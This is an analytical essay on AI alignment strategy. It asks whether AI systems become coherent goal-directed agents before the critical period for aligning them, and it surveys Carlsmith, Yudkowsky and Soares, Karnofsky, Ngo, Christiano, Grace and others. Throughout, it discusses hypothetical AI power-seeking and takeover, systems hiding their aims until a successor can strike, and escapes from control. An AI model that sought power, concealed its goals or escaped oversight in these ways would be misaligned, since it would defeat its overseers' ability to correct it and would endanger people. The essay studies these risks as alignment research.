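# Whether AI systems become coherent agents before or after the critical period for alignment

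## What the timing question asks

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend them to pursue. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes the aim of the research as techniques that ensure AI systems do not cause harm. Much of the research concerns goal-directed agents, which are systems that choose among plans by how well they bring about some outcome and keep pursuing that outcome when obstacles appear. For example, a program that books a train, finds it cancelled and books a coach so that the traveller still arrives by noon is an agent, at least for the length of the task, while a program that only looks up train times is not.

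Goal-directed agents worry researchers because money, computing power and freedom from interference help with nearly any goal. An agent with the wrong goal therefore has a reason to acquire them and to resist the people who would correct it. This is called instrumental convergence. The worry is greater when the goals are stable. A system has coherent agency when the same goals guide it across situations, prompts and time. A weakly agentic system can plan and act on a given task, but it has no goals of its own that persist from one task to the next.

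Many writers hold that every approach to AI eventually produces coherent agents. This convergence claim usually rests on three grounds. First, agents are commercially useful, since companies want AI that can finish a week-long coding project or run a business, which takes planning and persistence. Second, training may produce agents even when developers only train a model to predict the next word. Third, inconsistent preferences lose an agent money, since an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each swap and end up holding what it started with.

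All of this concerns where AI ends up and leaves the date open. Years might pass before coherent agents appear, and in that time AI might become transformative, meaning that its effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. AI might also do much of the research on aligning its successors. If the systems that do these things are still weakly agentic, it could matter a great deal which kind of AI developers build first, even though all kinds end up alike. If coherent agents are there from the start, the differences between kinds may vanish before anyone can use them. Even people who agree on what to fear disagree about the period before superhuman AI. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, lists what happens before the first such system as one of three questions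 the book does not settle.

### How much agency the danger requires

Agency comes in degrees, so no single date answers the question of when AI systems become agents. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the second essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, splits the matter into parts. He asks what has to be true of an AI system before it would "go rogue", that is, seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended. His conditions on its agency begin with these:

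- Agentic planning: the system can search over plans for achieving outcomes, choose between them by some criteria, and execute them.
- Planning-driven behaviour: a process of that kind actually drives what the system does in the case at hand. A language model may write a decent business plan on request without choosing its words by predicting their consequences and comparing those consequences with others.
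- Adequate execution coherence: the system's later behaviour holds together well enough that it carries out the plan and does not drop it for some other priority. People often fail here, as when someone resolves to go to the gym every day and then stays at home.

The system must also consider a rogue plan, which requires a good enough model of the world to notice that such plans exist. Some of its motives must concern outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for it to gain and use power. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might in principle benefit from breaking into extra computers, but it doesn't have time to. Finally, the system's incentives must favour the rogue plan over the best ordinary one, after it has weighed its chance of failure and any aversion it has to the means.

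None of this requires a system to keep one goal throughout its existence. Carlsmith requires only that planning drive behaviour "in this specific case", and execution coherence requires only that the system stick to a single plan from adoption to completion. Suppose a company gives an AI system a month to cut its computing bill. The system may have quite different priorities in its next job, and another prompt might have led it to behave differently in this one, so it lacks coherent agency as defined above. Within the month, it could still adopt and carry out a plan that involves seizing accounts nobody gave it. Carlsmith generally imagines agents working on a similar timescale, optimising for real-world objectives over more than a month.

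Stable long-term goals still matter, because copies of one system can work together easily if they share them, whereas copies with different goals have to negotiate. A system that hides its aims and waits for a stronger successor also needs the successor to share those aims. One alignment researcher, commenting on the LessWrong post *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, finds this scenario hard to believe because it requires one generation of models to act covertly for its own ends, yet hold back until a much later generation can strike. So coherence over one plan is probably enough for a serious break-out by a single system, but a takeover that needs many systems, or patience across generations, probably requires more. Writers who call coherence "already here" may mean coherence over one plan, while those who call it "far off" may mean the more demanding kind.

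Carlsmith judged in 2025 that existing AI agents already met the lesser kind's conditions on planning, execution and concern for outcomes, at least in weak forms. He found it harder to say whether they considered rogue plans or looked far enough ahead.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness as three separate properties. It defines a system as having advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Many smaller systems working together could qualify. This definition leaves out agency, so whether capability and agency arrive together is a factual question.

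### Rival definitions of the critical period

The answer also depends on what counts as the critical period. Loosely, it is the time when the alignment of very capable AI permanently succeeds or fails, but writers have defined it in several ways.

In a passage that appears in Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time an AI operates at a level of intelligence where unaligned operation kills everybody, since nobody survives to learn from the mistake. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Soares, describes this as a gap between Before and After. Adler's review quotes the passage: Before, the AI can neither kill everyone nor resist changes to its goals, and After, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. The book's online supplement compares this to a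 country deciding whether to make a man called Bob its dictator. The country could first make him mock dictator of a town, but the townspeople could still beat him up, and commanding the army would give him options he never had in the trial.

The alignment researcher in the LessWrong thread replies that there will be no single "Game Day". Developers release one model after another, each somewhat more capable and autonomous than the last, and he expects failures to grow gradually and people to learn from them. His opponents answer that a smooth path still has to cross the gap, and that methods for catching a treacherous AI get their real test only when some AI could win. Both points can be true, because his is about how long the critical period lasts and how much people learn during it, while theirs is about whether the last step differs in kind from the earlier ones.

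*On first critical tries in AI alignment* gives a way to weigh the two possibilities. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to poison, but poison is so unlikely that nobody minds. The moon landing was a critical try that succeeded because engineers had practised in lower-stakes settings that resembled the real one closely enough. Weakly agentic AI could provide similar practice for aligning coherent agents, but only if it resembles them closely enough.

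The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, uses a different marker, the "acute risk period", during which artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as broadly able as a person) threatens catastrophe and forces decisions under time pressure. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good outcome. Humanity needs a stable period in which to work out what long-run future it wants, so someone first has to end the acute risk period. That requires some risk-mitigating technology, which MIRI expected to come from AGI systems that carry out a small set of science and engineering tasks. Those systems have to be aligned, and should have no more capability than the tasks require. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI still hoped for a megaproject to end the acute risk period. Such a period has no precise start, but it ends when somebody removes the danger, whatever AI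 systems are like by then.

Other writers date the critical period by the arrival of transformative AI. This is the easiest marker to observe, because growth and employment figures would register the change. But the decisive time for alignment could come later or earlier. AI with little agency might transform the economy while nobody yet knows how to align its successors, or one company's success or failure at alignment might decide the outcome before any economic effects are visible.

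### Why the definition must leave agency out

The first of these markers makes the timing question trivial. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* makes the "first critical try" precise by tying it to a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability of AIs to kill or disempower all humans if they try. One agent may hold this advantage, or a set of agents that can coordinate, or agents that merely seek power at around the same time. Carlsmith chooses this marker because it picks out "the first point where we start banking on AI motivations". That suits his purpose, but anything that can try to take over, and has motivations for people to bank on, is already an agent in the sense that matters for the timing question. If the critical period begins when such agents exist, coherence cannot arrive after it.

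Carlsmith's later term, the "global vulnerability condition" (2025), also guarantees by definition that coherence comes early. In this condition, humanity keeps its power only if AIs do not choose to seek it, or if people succeed in restricting what the AIs can do. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake by defining the critical period as the time before dangerous agents appear, which guarantees that coherence comes late.

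Yudkowsky's wording partly avoids this problem. One of his examples is a system smart enough to build nanotechnology, whose operators have explicitly authorised it to do so. That system could do terrible damage with no goals beyond its instructions. The system in another example is much closer to an agent with goals of its own, because it gets onto the internet without permission and builds something smarter than itself.

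A commenter under *On first critical tries in AI alignment* defines the critical try in terms of a process rather than an agent. People have the option to start a new process that they are unlikely to stop even if it goes badly. There is a significant chance that it will go badly, which would sharply raise the odds of doom. The commenter's example is a set of powerful AI assistants that speed up research more than tenfold. People might control each assistant but have no strategy for controlling the whole.

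In this discussion, the critical period is the time when people, with whatever AI systems they have, settle whether AI much more capable than humans will be aligned. They might do so by committing to a training method that later developers cannot easily abandon, by relying on alignment research that weakly agentic systems did badly, or by building a coherent agent that escapes. Under this definition, coherence can come before, during or after the critical period, but nobody can be sure when the period begins or ends until it is over.

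### The argument in premises

With the terms fixed, the case for caring about the first kind of AI runs as follows.

1. Every approach to AI eventually produces coherent agents.
2. Whether AI much more capable than humans will be aligned depends heavily on what people and AI systems do during a limited critical period.
3. For most of that period, the AI systems that do the important work are weakly agentic.
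4. Weakly agentic systems are easier to align and correct than coherent agents, and they can do much of the work of aligning their successors.
5. Kinds of AI differ in how easy they are to align, and in how well they do that work, while they are still weakly agentic.
6. Alignment that people achieve in this way survives when later systems become coherent agents.
7. Therefore the kind of AI that comes first affects whether AI much more capable than humans will be aligned, even though all kinds end alike.

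The first premise is a concession to the other side. If it is false, some kinds of AI never become coherent agents, and the choice between kinds matters more. The third premise is the timing claim. Its defenders expect the pressures towards coherence to act slowly. How strong the claim is also depends on takeoff speed, which is how fast AI capability rises from roughly human level to far beyond it.

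The fourth premise describes bootstrapping, which means using earlier AI systems to align later, more capable ones. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith treats this as one application of a wider project he calls "AI for AI safety". He also thinks people can probably get a large amount of useful intellectual work from systems that do not plan coherently or that look only a short way ahead. For example, he notes that searching code for hidden backdoors does not seem to require long-term aims.

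The sixth premise assumes path dependence, meaning that the end state depends on the order of events as well as on where the pressures lead. The good behaviour of present systems is weak support for the premise. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay that began as an internal document at the AI company Anthropic, rates most current language models "pretty well aligned" but still considers alignment unsolved.

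Someone can reject the third premise and still accept the conclusion. In 2017, MIRI argued that developers should steer early towards approaches that are easy to understand and align, because it did not expect most approaches to be alignable later without delays of several years. On that reasoning, the kind of AI developed first matters because there will be no time to replace it, however early coherent agents arrive.

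### The possible orders of events

The third and fourth premises concern the order in which AI becomes useful for alignment research, transformative, and coherently agentic. The window is the time between the first AI systems that can do much useful alignment research and the first coherent agents too capable to correct.

| Order | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Useful, transformative, coherent | Weakly agentic systems help with alignment and change the world before coherent agents exist. The argument is at its strongest. |
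| Useful, coherent, transformative | A window opens, but mostly inside AI companies, before the wider world has felt much effect. |
| Transformative, useful, coherent | Humans face a changing world without AI help on alignment at first. The help arrives before coherent agents do. |
| Transformative, coherent, useful | Weakly agentic AI changes the world but does little for alignment. Humans have to prepare for coherent agents largely alone. |
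| Coherent, useful, transformative | Every AI that can help with alignment may have goals of its own, so people must check its work with that in mind. Its mistakes may still be survivable. |
| Coherent, transformative, useful | Coherent agents change the world before any AI can help align them. Bootstrapping comes too late. |

Each event is a threshold in a gradual change, so people will disagree about the month in which AI crossed it. The last two rows are less bleak than they may look, because early coherent agents might be weak enough for researchers to study, retrain or switch off. The window closes only when coherent agents become too capable for that, so early coherence does not by itself mean a short window.

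## The view that useful AI comes before coherent agency

Some people expect weakly agentic systems to do the important work for most of the critical period. They think AI will do a great deal of science, including some alignment research, while it still lacks stable goals of its own. They rarely claim that it will stay weakly agentic.

### Karnofsky's tool

The view predates today's language models. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. The institute was developing theory for a "Friendly" AI, one with goals that are safe for humanity. Karnofsky debated the value of this work with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer, in a phone call and then in six weeks of emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn thought the work might save the world, but Karnofsky doubted it, largely because of timing.

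He expected a human working with a computer to surpass unaided humans in any given domain before a computer did so alone. He thought this would also be true of the study of intelligence. By the time anyone could build AGI, people would have far better tools for thinking about it, so whatever the institute had worked out with the tools of 2011 would be obsolete. For example, he imagined a "philosopher AI" that could do philosophy at a superhuman level but nothing else.

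AGI might arrive too suddenly for that. Even then, Karnofsky thought, the first AGI would probably work like Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user can change the settings or ignore the route, and the program has no reason to trick anyone into driving a particular way. His 2012 critique of the institute, in the part that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, describes a tool and an agent as two-step programs:

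- A tool (1) calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given the data it already has, and (2) summarises the calculation for the user, including the action, its likely intermediate results and other actions that score well.
- An agent (1) makes the same calculation and (2) carries out the action.

Karnofsky argued that programmers can leave out the part of a program that acts whenever they can separate it from the part that calculates, and that they can separate the two in nearly all existing software.

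Karnofsky had sketched the tool for Tallinn as a few lines of code. The program turns the user's request into a scoring rule. For each action on a fixed list, it predicts the outcome from a fixed set of data and scores that outcome. It then displays the action with the highest score. Only the prediction function would have to exceed what people and computers could already do, and Karnofsky saw no reason why a better predictor would start acquiring hardware or rewriting itself.

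In 2012 he concluded that a general AI run as a tool could probably help so much with the safety problem that all previous theory of Friendliness would be moot. People could inspect its reasoning and use it to test a proposed goal before giving that goal to an agent.

Yudkowsky published a reply rejecting the proposal, but Tallinn's objection bears more directly on timing. He pointed out that very little separates such a tool from an agent, because someone only has to write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool and acts on the answers. For example, the program could keep asking which packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. He added that groups with rival tools would want to cut the time their tools spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky granted that adding such a program would probably be easy. But he argued that a tool clever enough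 to improve its own intelligence could already produce medical advances or superweapons, so he expected its owner to ask for those before asking it to modify itself.

This answer supports the claim that usefulness comes first, but the critical period could end badly even if there are no coherent agents. Karnofsky himself called such a tool enormously dangerous, because a greedy owner could use it to take control of the world.

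Near the end of the exchange, Tallinn summarised Karnofsky's position as more than 99% confidence that the first AGI would be a tool, have no harmful side effects, and not be used to create another kind of AGI. Karnofsky accepted this as close enough for their purposes. Tallinn put the probability of all this below 10%, and probably below 1% after weighing further evidence, partly because so many things had to hold at once.

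Later developments support Tallinn's argument about the loop. Many of today's AI agents are language models that a fairly simple program calls repeatedly, passing on their outputs as commands. But such a loop makes a system agentic only for the length of a task, and the system may have no goals that outlast the task. Karnofsky's broader expectation about humans working with AI tools could still be right, so long as the tools do enough useful work before coherent agents appear.

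### "Eventually" carries no date

The convergence claim doesn't conflict with any of this. If AI becomes useful for alignment research on date *u* and the window closes on date *c*, the window's length is *c* − *u*. The convergence claim implies only that *c* arrives eventually, so the window could be long enough to finish the research, too short, or closed before AI becomes useful.

An argument about speed is therefore needed to show that AI systems will become coherent agents before the critical period for alignment, and not just eventually. The usual reasons to expect coherent agency don't provide one. Commercial demand encourages developers to build agents, but only as far as buyers find them worth the trouble. Training may produce agents, but that depends on what developers train for. Inconsistent preferences can cost an agent money, but the loss may be small, or nobody may be around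 to exploit the inconsistency.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, makes this point while conceding a good deal to her opponents. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she defends the third of those grounds against the researcher Rohin Shah. Shah had objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. For example, a creature twitching on the ground is a perfect maximiser if it values exactly that series of twitches. He argued that a requirement which rules out no behaviour cannot show that AI will be dangerous.

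Grace answers that the pressure towards coherence acts on a system's actual preferences. Imagine an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can no longer go in the mornings. If the program prefers better memberships and more money but weighs them inconsistently, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change, even if an observer could invent a taste that explains its choices. Its designers may correct it, or more consistent competitors may displace it. Grace expects the corrected program to keep roughly the same preferences and pursue them with less waste, which makes it more goal-directed.

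She grants that the force exists but doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the force is. It has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, though she adds that well-designed computers have quickly done things that took biological and cultural evolution a very long time.

Attempts to repair incoherent preferences can also fail. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a creature that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict between oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. Grace guesses that such failures are rarer than successful repairs.

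In the 2022 essay, Grace also considers how much goal-directedness a disaster requires. A rock has too little and a perfect utility maximiser would presumably have enough, but no physical system can be one because the computation is intractable. Grace calls systems that push towards goals without being maximisers "pseudo-agents". Weak pseudo-agents make some outcome much more likely without searching for new routes to it or modifying themselves to pursue it better. She imagines a robot that tidies a house using a huge number of reflexes, each linking a situation to a movement. None of the reflexes leads it to think about improving itself, so it has no internal push towards coherence.

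Buyers want AI that can take an objective and work out the steps, but if strong maximisers tend to produce nasty surprises, buyers may prefer systems that stop well short of maximising. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace expects the market to settle on more agency than is good for society, since some of the harm falls on people other than the buyers, but she sees no reason to expect a very high degree of agency.

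If the pressures toward coherence are weak and systems must become much more agentic before they are dangerous, coherence will come late. Suppose agency could be measured from 0 to 100, and present systems scored 20. If systems become dangerous at 80 and the pressures add 5 points a year, they take twelve years to get there. If they become dangerous at 60 and the pressures add 20 points a year, they take two. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Grace's argument is therefore a good reason not to be confident that coherence will come early, but it gives little support to confidence that it will come late.

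The human example is also awkward for the late view. Human inconsistency suggests that the force towards coherence is weak, but it may equally suggest that a system needs little coherence to be dangerous. People are inconsistent, get distracted and abandon their plans, yet they came to dominate the planet. Grace concedes that humans resemble utility maximisers closely enough to be alarming. Carlsmith's conditions for going rogue require coherence only over a single plan, so an inconsistent system might still meet them.

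Grace described what the world might look like if she was right. Most demand would be for systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which transform an input without trying to bring about any outcome. Companies would have no trouble building non-agentic AI, and nobody would ever observe an incoherent AI making itself more coherent. Her description of demand now looks wrong, because developers compete to build models that can finish longer software tasks alone. A model making itself more coherent would be stronger evidence against her, but this competition does not show that any model has done so.

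### An economy of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how AI could become extremely capable without a general-purpose agent at the centre. He complained that studies of superintelligence usually treat it as a rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative.

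In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) starts from the fact that today's AI systems perform tasks. He argues that research and development is also a collection of tasks, so AI can automate it piece by piece. Once this includes the development of AI, technology improves itself recursively. The result is a growing stock of services and the ability to produce new ones on demand, an ability he counts as general intelligence. Customers can order agents too, but in a passage quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, Drexler denies that agents are a "natural or necessary engine of progress".

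If he is right, even a rapid loop of AI improving AI would not by itself bring coherence early, which removes one popular reason for thinking that the window must be short. But customer demand could still bring it early. If agents are an optional product that the system can supply on request, they may arrive as soon as they are profitable.

### Ngo's forecast and Yudkowsky's margin notes

In September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote up a version of the general view that was closer to a prediction, which MIRI published with comments from Yudkowsky and others. Ngo pointed out that AI had succeeded at chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding with far less generality than people had expected these to require. He expected the trend to continue until after AI had overtaken people at proving theorems, writing software, much other office work and many kinds of science.

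Read strictly, this forecast is only about generality. Ngo linked it to danger in a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He found it very plausible that AI would eventually surpass humans at everything, including power-seeking, but he hoped it would first surpass them at the most useful and least worrying things.

The hope that useful AI would come before coherent agency rested on comparative advantage. Evolution made humans good at expanding into new territory, gathering resources and fighting, but did little to make them good at mathematics or at reasoning about alignment. An AI that improves at everything might therefore surpass people at mathematics while they can still match it in the more dangerous skills. Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky that at the highest levels of intelligence it becomes very hard to stop a system from treating people as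 means to its ends. But he doubted that claims about those levels hold in what he called the "relevant period", when AI is somewhat or even much better than humans at tasks such as alignment research.

The 2021 document supports this view with an analogy to chimpanzees. Ngo thought chimps have fairly general intelligence but cannot do science, mainly because evolution never directed that intelligence at it. Similarly, an AI trained only to answer questions might reach human level at that task and still struggle to influence the world. Barnes, another commenter, was unconvinced because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her much more alike than surviving among chimps and doing science. This is a serious weakness in the analogy, because a system that can accurately predict the result of each possible action already has most of what it needs to choose one.

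Yudkowsky's comments show that he and Ngo disagreed about less than Ngo thought. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, before the world ended, but not that one might design nanomachinery for protein-built factories to make. He considered these different orders of problem and thought that only the nanomachinery could lead to an impact large enough to settle humanity's fate. He also said that someone could turn an AI that only produces plans into an agent by adding a switch that routes its outputs to a motor. He asked Ngo which restricted set of questions would be enough to save the world without requiring dangerous machinery inside the system.

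They also differed about training, and here the disagreement has a direct effect on dates. Ngo expected three kinds of training to contribute to AGI:

- predicting text, code and video;
- earning rewards for doing well on bounded tasks;
- earning rewards for achieving long-term goals in rich environments.

Most of his probability of catastrophe came from AGI trained mainly on long-term goals. He thought such AGI was a long way off, because long-term feedback from the real world comes slowly and realistic artificial environments are hard to build. He expected AI trained on bounded tasks to have changed the strategic situation by then.

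Yudkowsky agreed that there were "years, plural" at the pace of 2021, and allowed that keeping tasks bounded might help. But he didn't think the need for environments would delay developers for long, because setting a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it. If he is right, developers can start training on long-term goals much sooner than Ngo expected, and the period of useful bounded systems will be shorter.

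Ngo's own forecast also allows for a short period. He told Filan that he expected systems to beat humans at many tasks lasting five minutes, an hour or possibly a day before they could handle strategically vital work lasting six months or a year. He also expected each tenfold increase in duration to be about as hard as the last. AI that can work competently for a day would then be only a few tenfold increases from AI that can work for a year.

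### The forecast against 2026

Five years later, the mathematics and programming parts of Ngo's forecast look good. In mid-January 2026, a forecaster who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) published predictions about what AI would do that year. By early March, the prediction for the length of software task that AI could complete half the time already looked too low. The forecaster had also predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After news that AI had proved dozens of esoteric theorems, the forecaster at first decided that this prediction had clearly failed, but on a closer look found the matter more ambiguous.

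AI began doing research mathematics and long programming tasks sooner than at least one professional observer expected, and people remain in charge. This is evidence against the view that AI would need dangerous general agency before it could do original mathematics. It is much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he said in 2021 that AI might solve even the Riemann hypothesis before it had such agency. He and Ngo made much the same prediction about theorem-proving.

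The results also fall short of fulfilling Ngo's forecast. Proving many obscure theorems does not make a system superhuman at mathematics in general, and his list included many kinds of science and office work as well. Mathematics and programming are unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests, which gives developers a plentiful and easily obtained training signal. Much alignment research cannot be checked this way, so the early success may reflect training on checkable tasks and may not mean that useful alignment work will come equally early.

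Ngo also hoped that power-seeking would come later, and counting theorems cannot test that. The absence of a catastrophe by 2026 is weak evidence, since anyone who expects the danger only at a higher level of capability also expected no catastrophe by then. We could tell the two views apart if an AI greatly advanced alignment, or another field that offers a way to end the danger, and still showed no sign of goals of its own.

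### Christiano's smoother version

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defends a version of the view that doesn't depend on distinguishing tools from agents. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that Yudkowsky is probably wrong about how useful AI will become, including for alignment, before it is catastrophically dangerous. Christiano expects AI to generate ideas, notice problems with them and suggest changes in a small way well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can do that, he expects it to greatly speed up alignment research as well.

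He thinks AI will do research and development much as people do and get gradually better at it, with no special threshold at which it becomes smart enough to improve itself. He also doubts that capable systems could hide their abilities while waiting for a chance to strike, since developers constantly train AI to do impressive things and this training weeds out systems that hold back. He expects early transformative systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, at first alongside many humans.

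Christiano assumes less than Karnofsky did, because an AI with its own goals could still be useful for alignment as long as it cannot yet overpower people. His claim could be true even if coherent agents come first, provided the early ones are weak, so evidence for it is not necessarily evidence that coherence comes late.

He also accepts that the gap might be short. He thinks AI will probably take years rather than decades to go from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognisable, and he sees a real chance that it takes months. AI could go from doing a tiny minority of intellectual work to doing a large majority of it within a few years. He grants that help from AI does not eliminate the alignment problem, and he states most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky without arguing for them.

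His point is that AI speeds up both kinds of research, but an equal speedup would not change which finishes first. Suppose that without AI help, developers would need ten more years to build uncontrollable AI and researchers would need fifteen to learn how to align it. If AI doubles the pace of both, the times fall to five years and seven and a half, and alignment still comes too late. The order changes only if AI helps alignment research more than it helps capabilities research, or if people give alignment a larger share of the AI labour.

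## The view that coherent agency comes with the capabilities that matter

Karnofsky, Ngo and Christiano all expect AI to do very valuable work while people can still correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is unlikely, because they believe the valuable work and the danger come from the same abilities. To achieve something hard in the real world, a system has to search for plans that work and keep adjusting them when things go wrong. In their view, a system that does this well enough to settle humanity's fate is already most of the way to being a dangerous agent. If they are right, the period when AI can do such work and people can still correct it will be very short or will never come.

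### The search inside the tool

Yudkowsky gave an early version of the argument in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Karnofsky's sketch of a tool scores every action on a fixed list and displays the best one. Yudkowsky pointed out that this can't work on hard problems, because the list would be far too long. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Route planners typically use a rough estimate of the remaining distance to decide which routes to explore, and faster ones settle for a good route that may not be the best. The program's answer therefore depends on how it searches as well as how it scores the options.

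Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can work out exactly what a series of turns does to the cube, but finding the shortest solution is much harder. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. People did this by studying the structure of the problem and writing new code. A tool that outdid humanity at such problems would also have to do original research, so it would need more than Karnofsky's human-quality prediction function running on better hardware.

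Displaying the answer also causes problems. Suppose the tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, but nobody can verify that the protein folds as predicted. The users might then require plans they can understand, but the program would have to choose its explanations by predicting how each one will affect the users' beliefs. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

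Yudkowsky concluded that building a tool safely takes much the same expertise as building an agent safely, because the two are more alike on the inside than on the outside. He did not conclude that tools are worse. If the shared part is also the dangerous part, a period in which developers build only tools postpones the danger less than Karnofsky hoped. But a search that ends when the answer appears on the screen need not leave the program with a goal that carries over to the next question, so a program could give the patient that terrible answer without being a coherent agent.

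In his September 2021 debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky connected the search for plans to the kind of help from AI that would matter most. As Shah (2022) summarised the argument in the *Alignment Newsletter*, developers will very probably keep improving AI until they reach AGI. Then either the world is destroyed, or someone uses an AI system for a "pivotal act" that prevents careless developers from destroying it later. Both outcomes require plans that change the world on a huge scale, and the simplest way to get such plans is to build a system that reasons about consequences.

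Soares has made a similar point about curing cancer. He thinks that, of all possible plans for a cure, most of those with a real chance of working involve reasoning about consequences and acquiring resources. If he is right, a developer who selects for plans that work would also be selecting for those features, whether or not anyone wanted them.

The argument depends heavily on the AI's help being decisive. If thousands of modest contributions add up to a solution, no single system has to produce a plan that changes the world. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that developers don't need to give AI of intermediate capability long-term goals that would remain safe under extreme optimisation. It describes this kind of AI as the most important for automating safety work. Yudkowsky's reasoning is therefore stronger for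 a system that saves the world alone than for a large research effort that uses many limited systems.

### Why a tool stage might be brief

Even if the first useful systems are tools, they may not stay in use for long. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools, because agents act faster and learn better.

The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up one of its steps. If a human overseer accounts for a share *h* of the time a decision takes, improving the machine can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if the overseer of a trading program accounts for half the time each trade takes, a better program can at most double the speed of trading. As the machine improves, the human's share of the time grows, and so does the benefit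 of removing the human.

The argument about learning is that an agent can do everything a tool can, since it can choose to only answer. Given enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, it should perform at least as well as a tool. It should perform better when acting helps, because it can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next.

Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the shift. His example of chess also suggests that the shift can take a while. In "advanced chess", humans play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, players left more of the game to the program and mostly picked among its suggestions. Around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking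 on the wrong square. So human judgement added something for roughly a decade. A similar decade in alignment research would be a long window, although companies with more money at stake might remove their human overseers sooner.

Gwern also uses a very broad notion of agency. He counts some actions that happen entirely inside a computation, such as a neural network attending to one part of its input. Passengers would rather have a car that drives them than one that gives them directions, but they don't need it to have goals that last beyond the trip. Gwern gives good reasons to expect weakly agentic systems to replace passive tools quickly, but we would need another argument to conclude that those systems will have stable goals.

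### Soares on wanting and long tasks

Soares argued for this view in November 2023, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Some people had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much, and were asking those who had predicted agents when they would change their minds. Soares replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that the two observations were "more-or-less the same fact".

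He defines wanting by observable behavior. A system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, whatever was going on inside it. This kind of wanting comes in degrees. A chess program has some, because it steers towards checkmate however its opponent plays.

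His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Long tasks in the real world bring surprises that nobody can foresee.
2. A system that drifts to a new target after each surprise will not reliably reach its original one.
3. A system that reliably succeeds must therefore keep returning to some target after surprises.
4. A system that does this wants something in the behaviourist sense.
5. What it wants need not be what its developers trained it to do or what its users asked for.

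Soares had argued in an earlier comment, which readers quoted under the post, that a planner can't avoid the third step by working everything out in advance and giving a machine the finished plan to follow. In a biology laboratory, each experiment depends on the results of the ones before it. If every experiment had just three possible results, a complete plan for twenty experiments would have to cover about 3.5 billion possible sequences of results. A surprising result can also force a biologist to rethink the subject, and the planner would need time to do that rethinking in advance for every possible surprise, including those that never happen. It takes far less work to include a reasoner that can interpret the results that actually come in.

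Chess has the same problem on a smaller scale. No program can list all its moves at the start of a game, because they depend on what the opponent does. Soares considers asking an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, for a plan to do something comparably complicated. The oracle might be useless because it finds no plan or runs out of time and memory. It might return a plan that involves running a reasoner as events unfold, in which case people would have to align the reasoner. Or it might require a constant supply of observations and return one small, inscrutable action at a time, in which case people would have to align the oracle itself.

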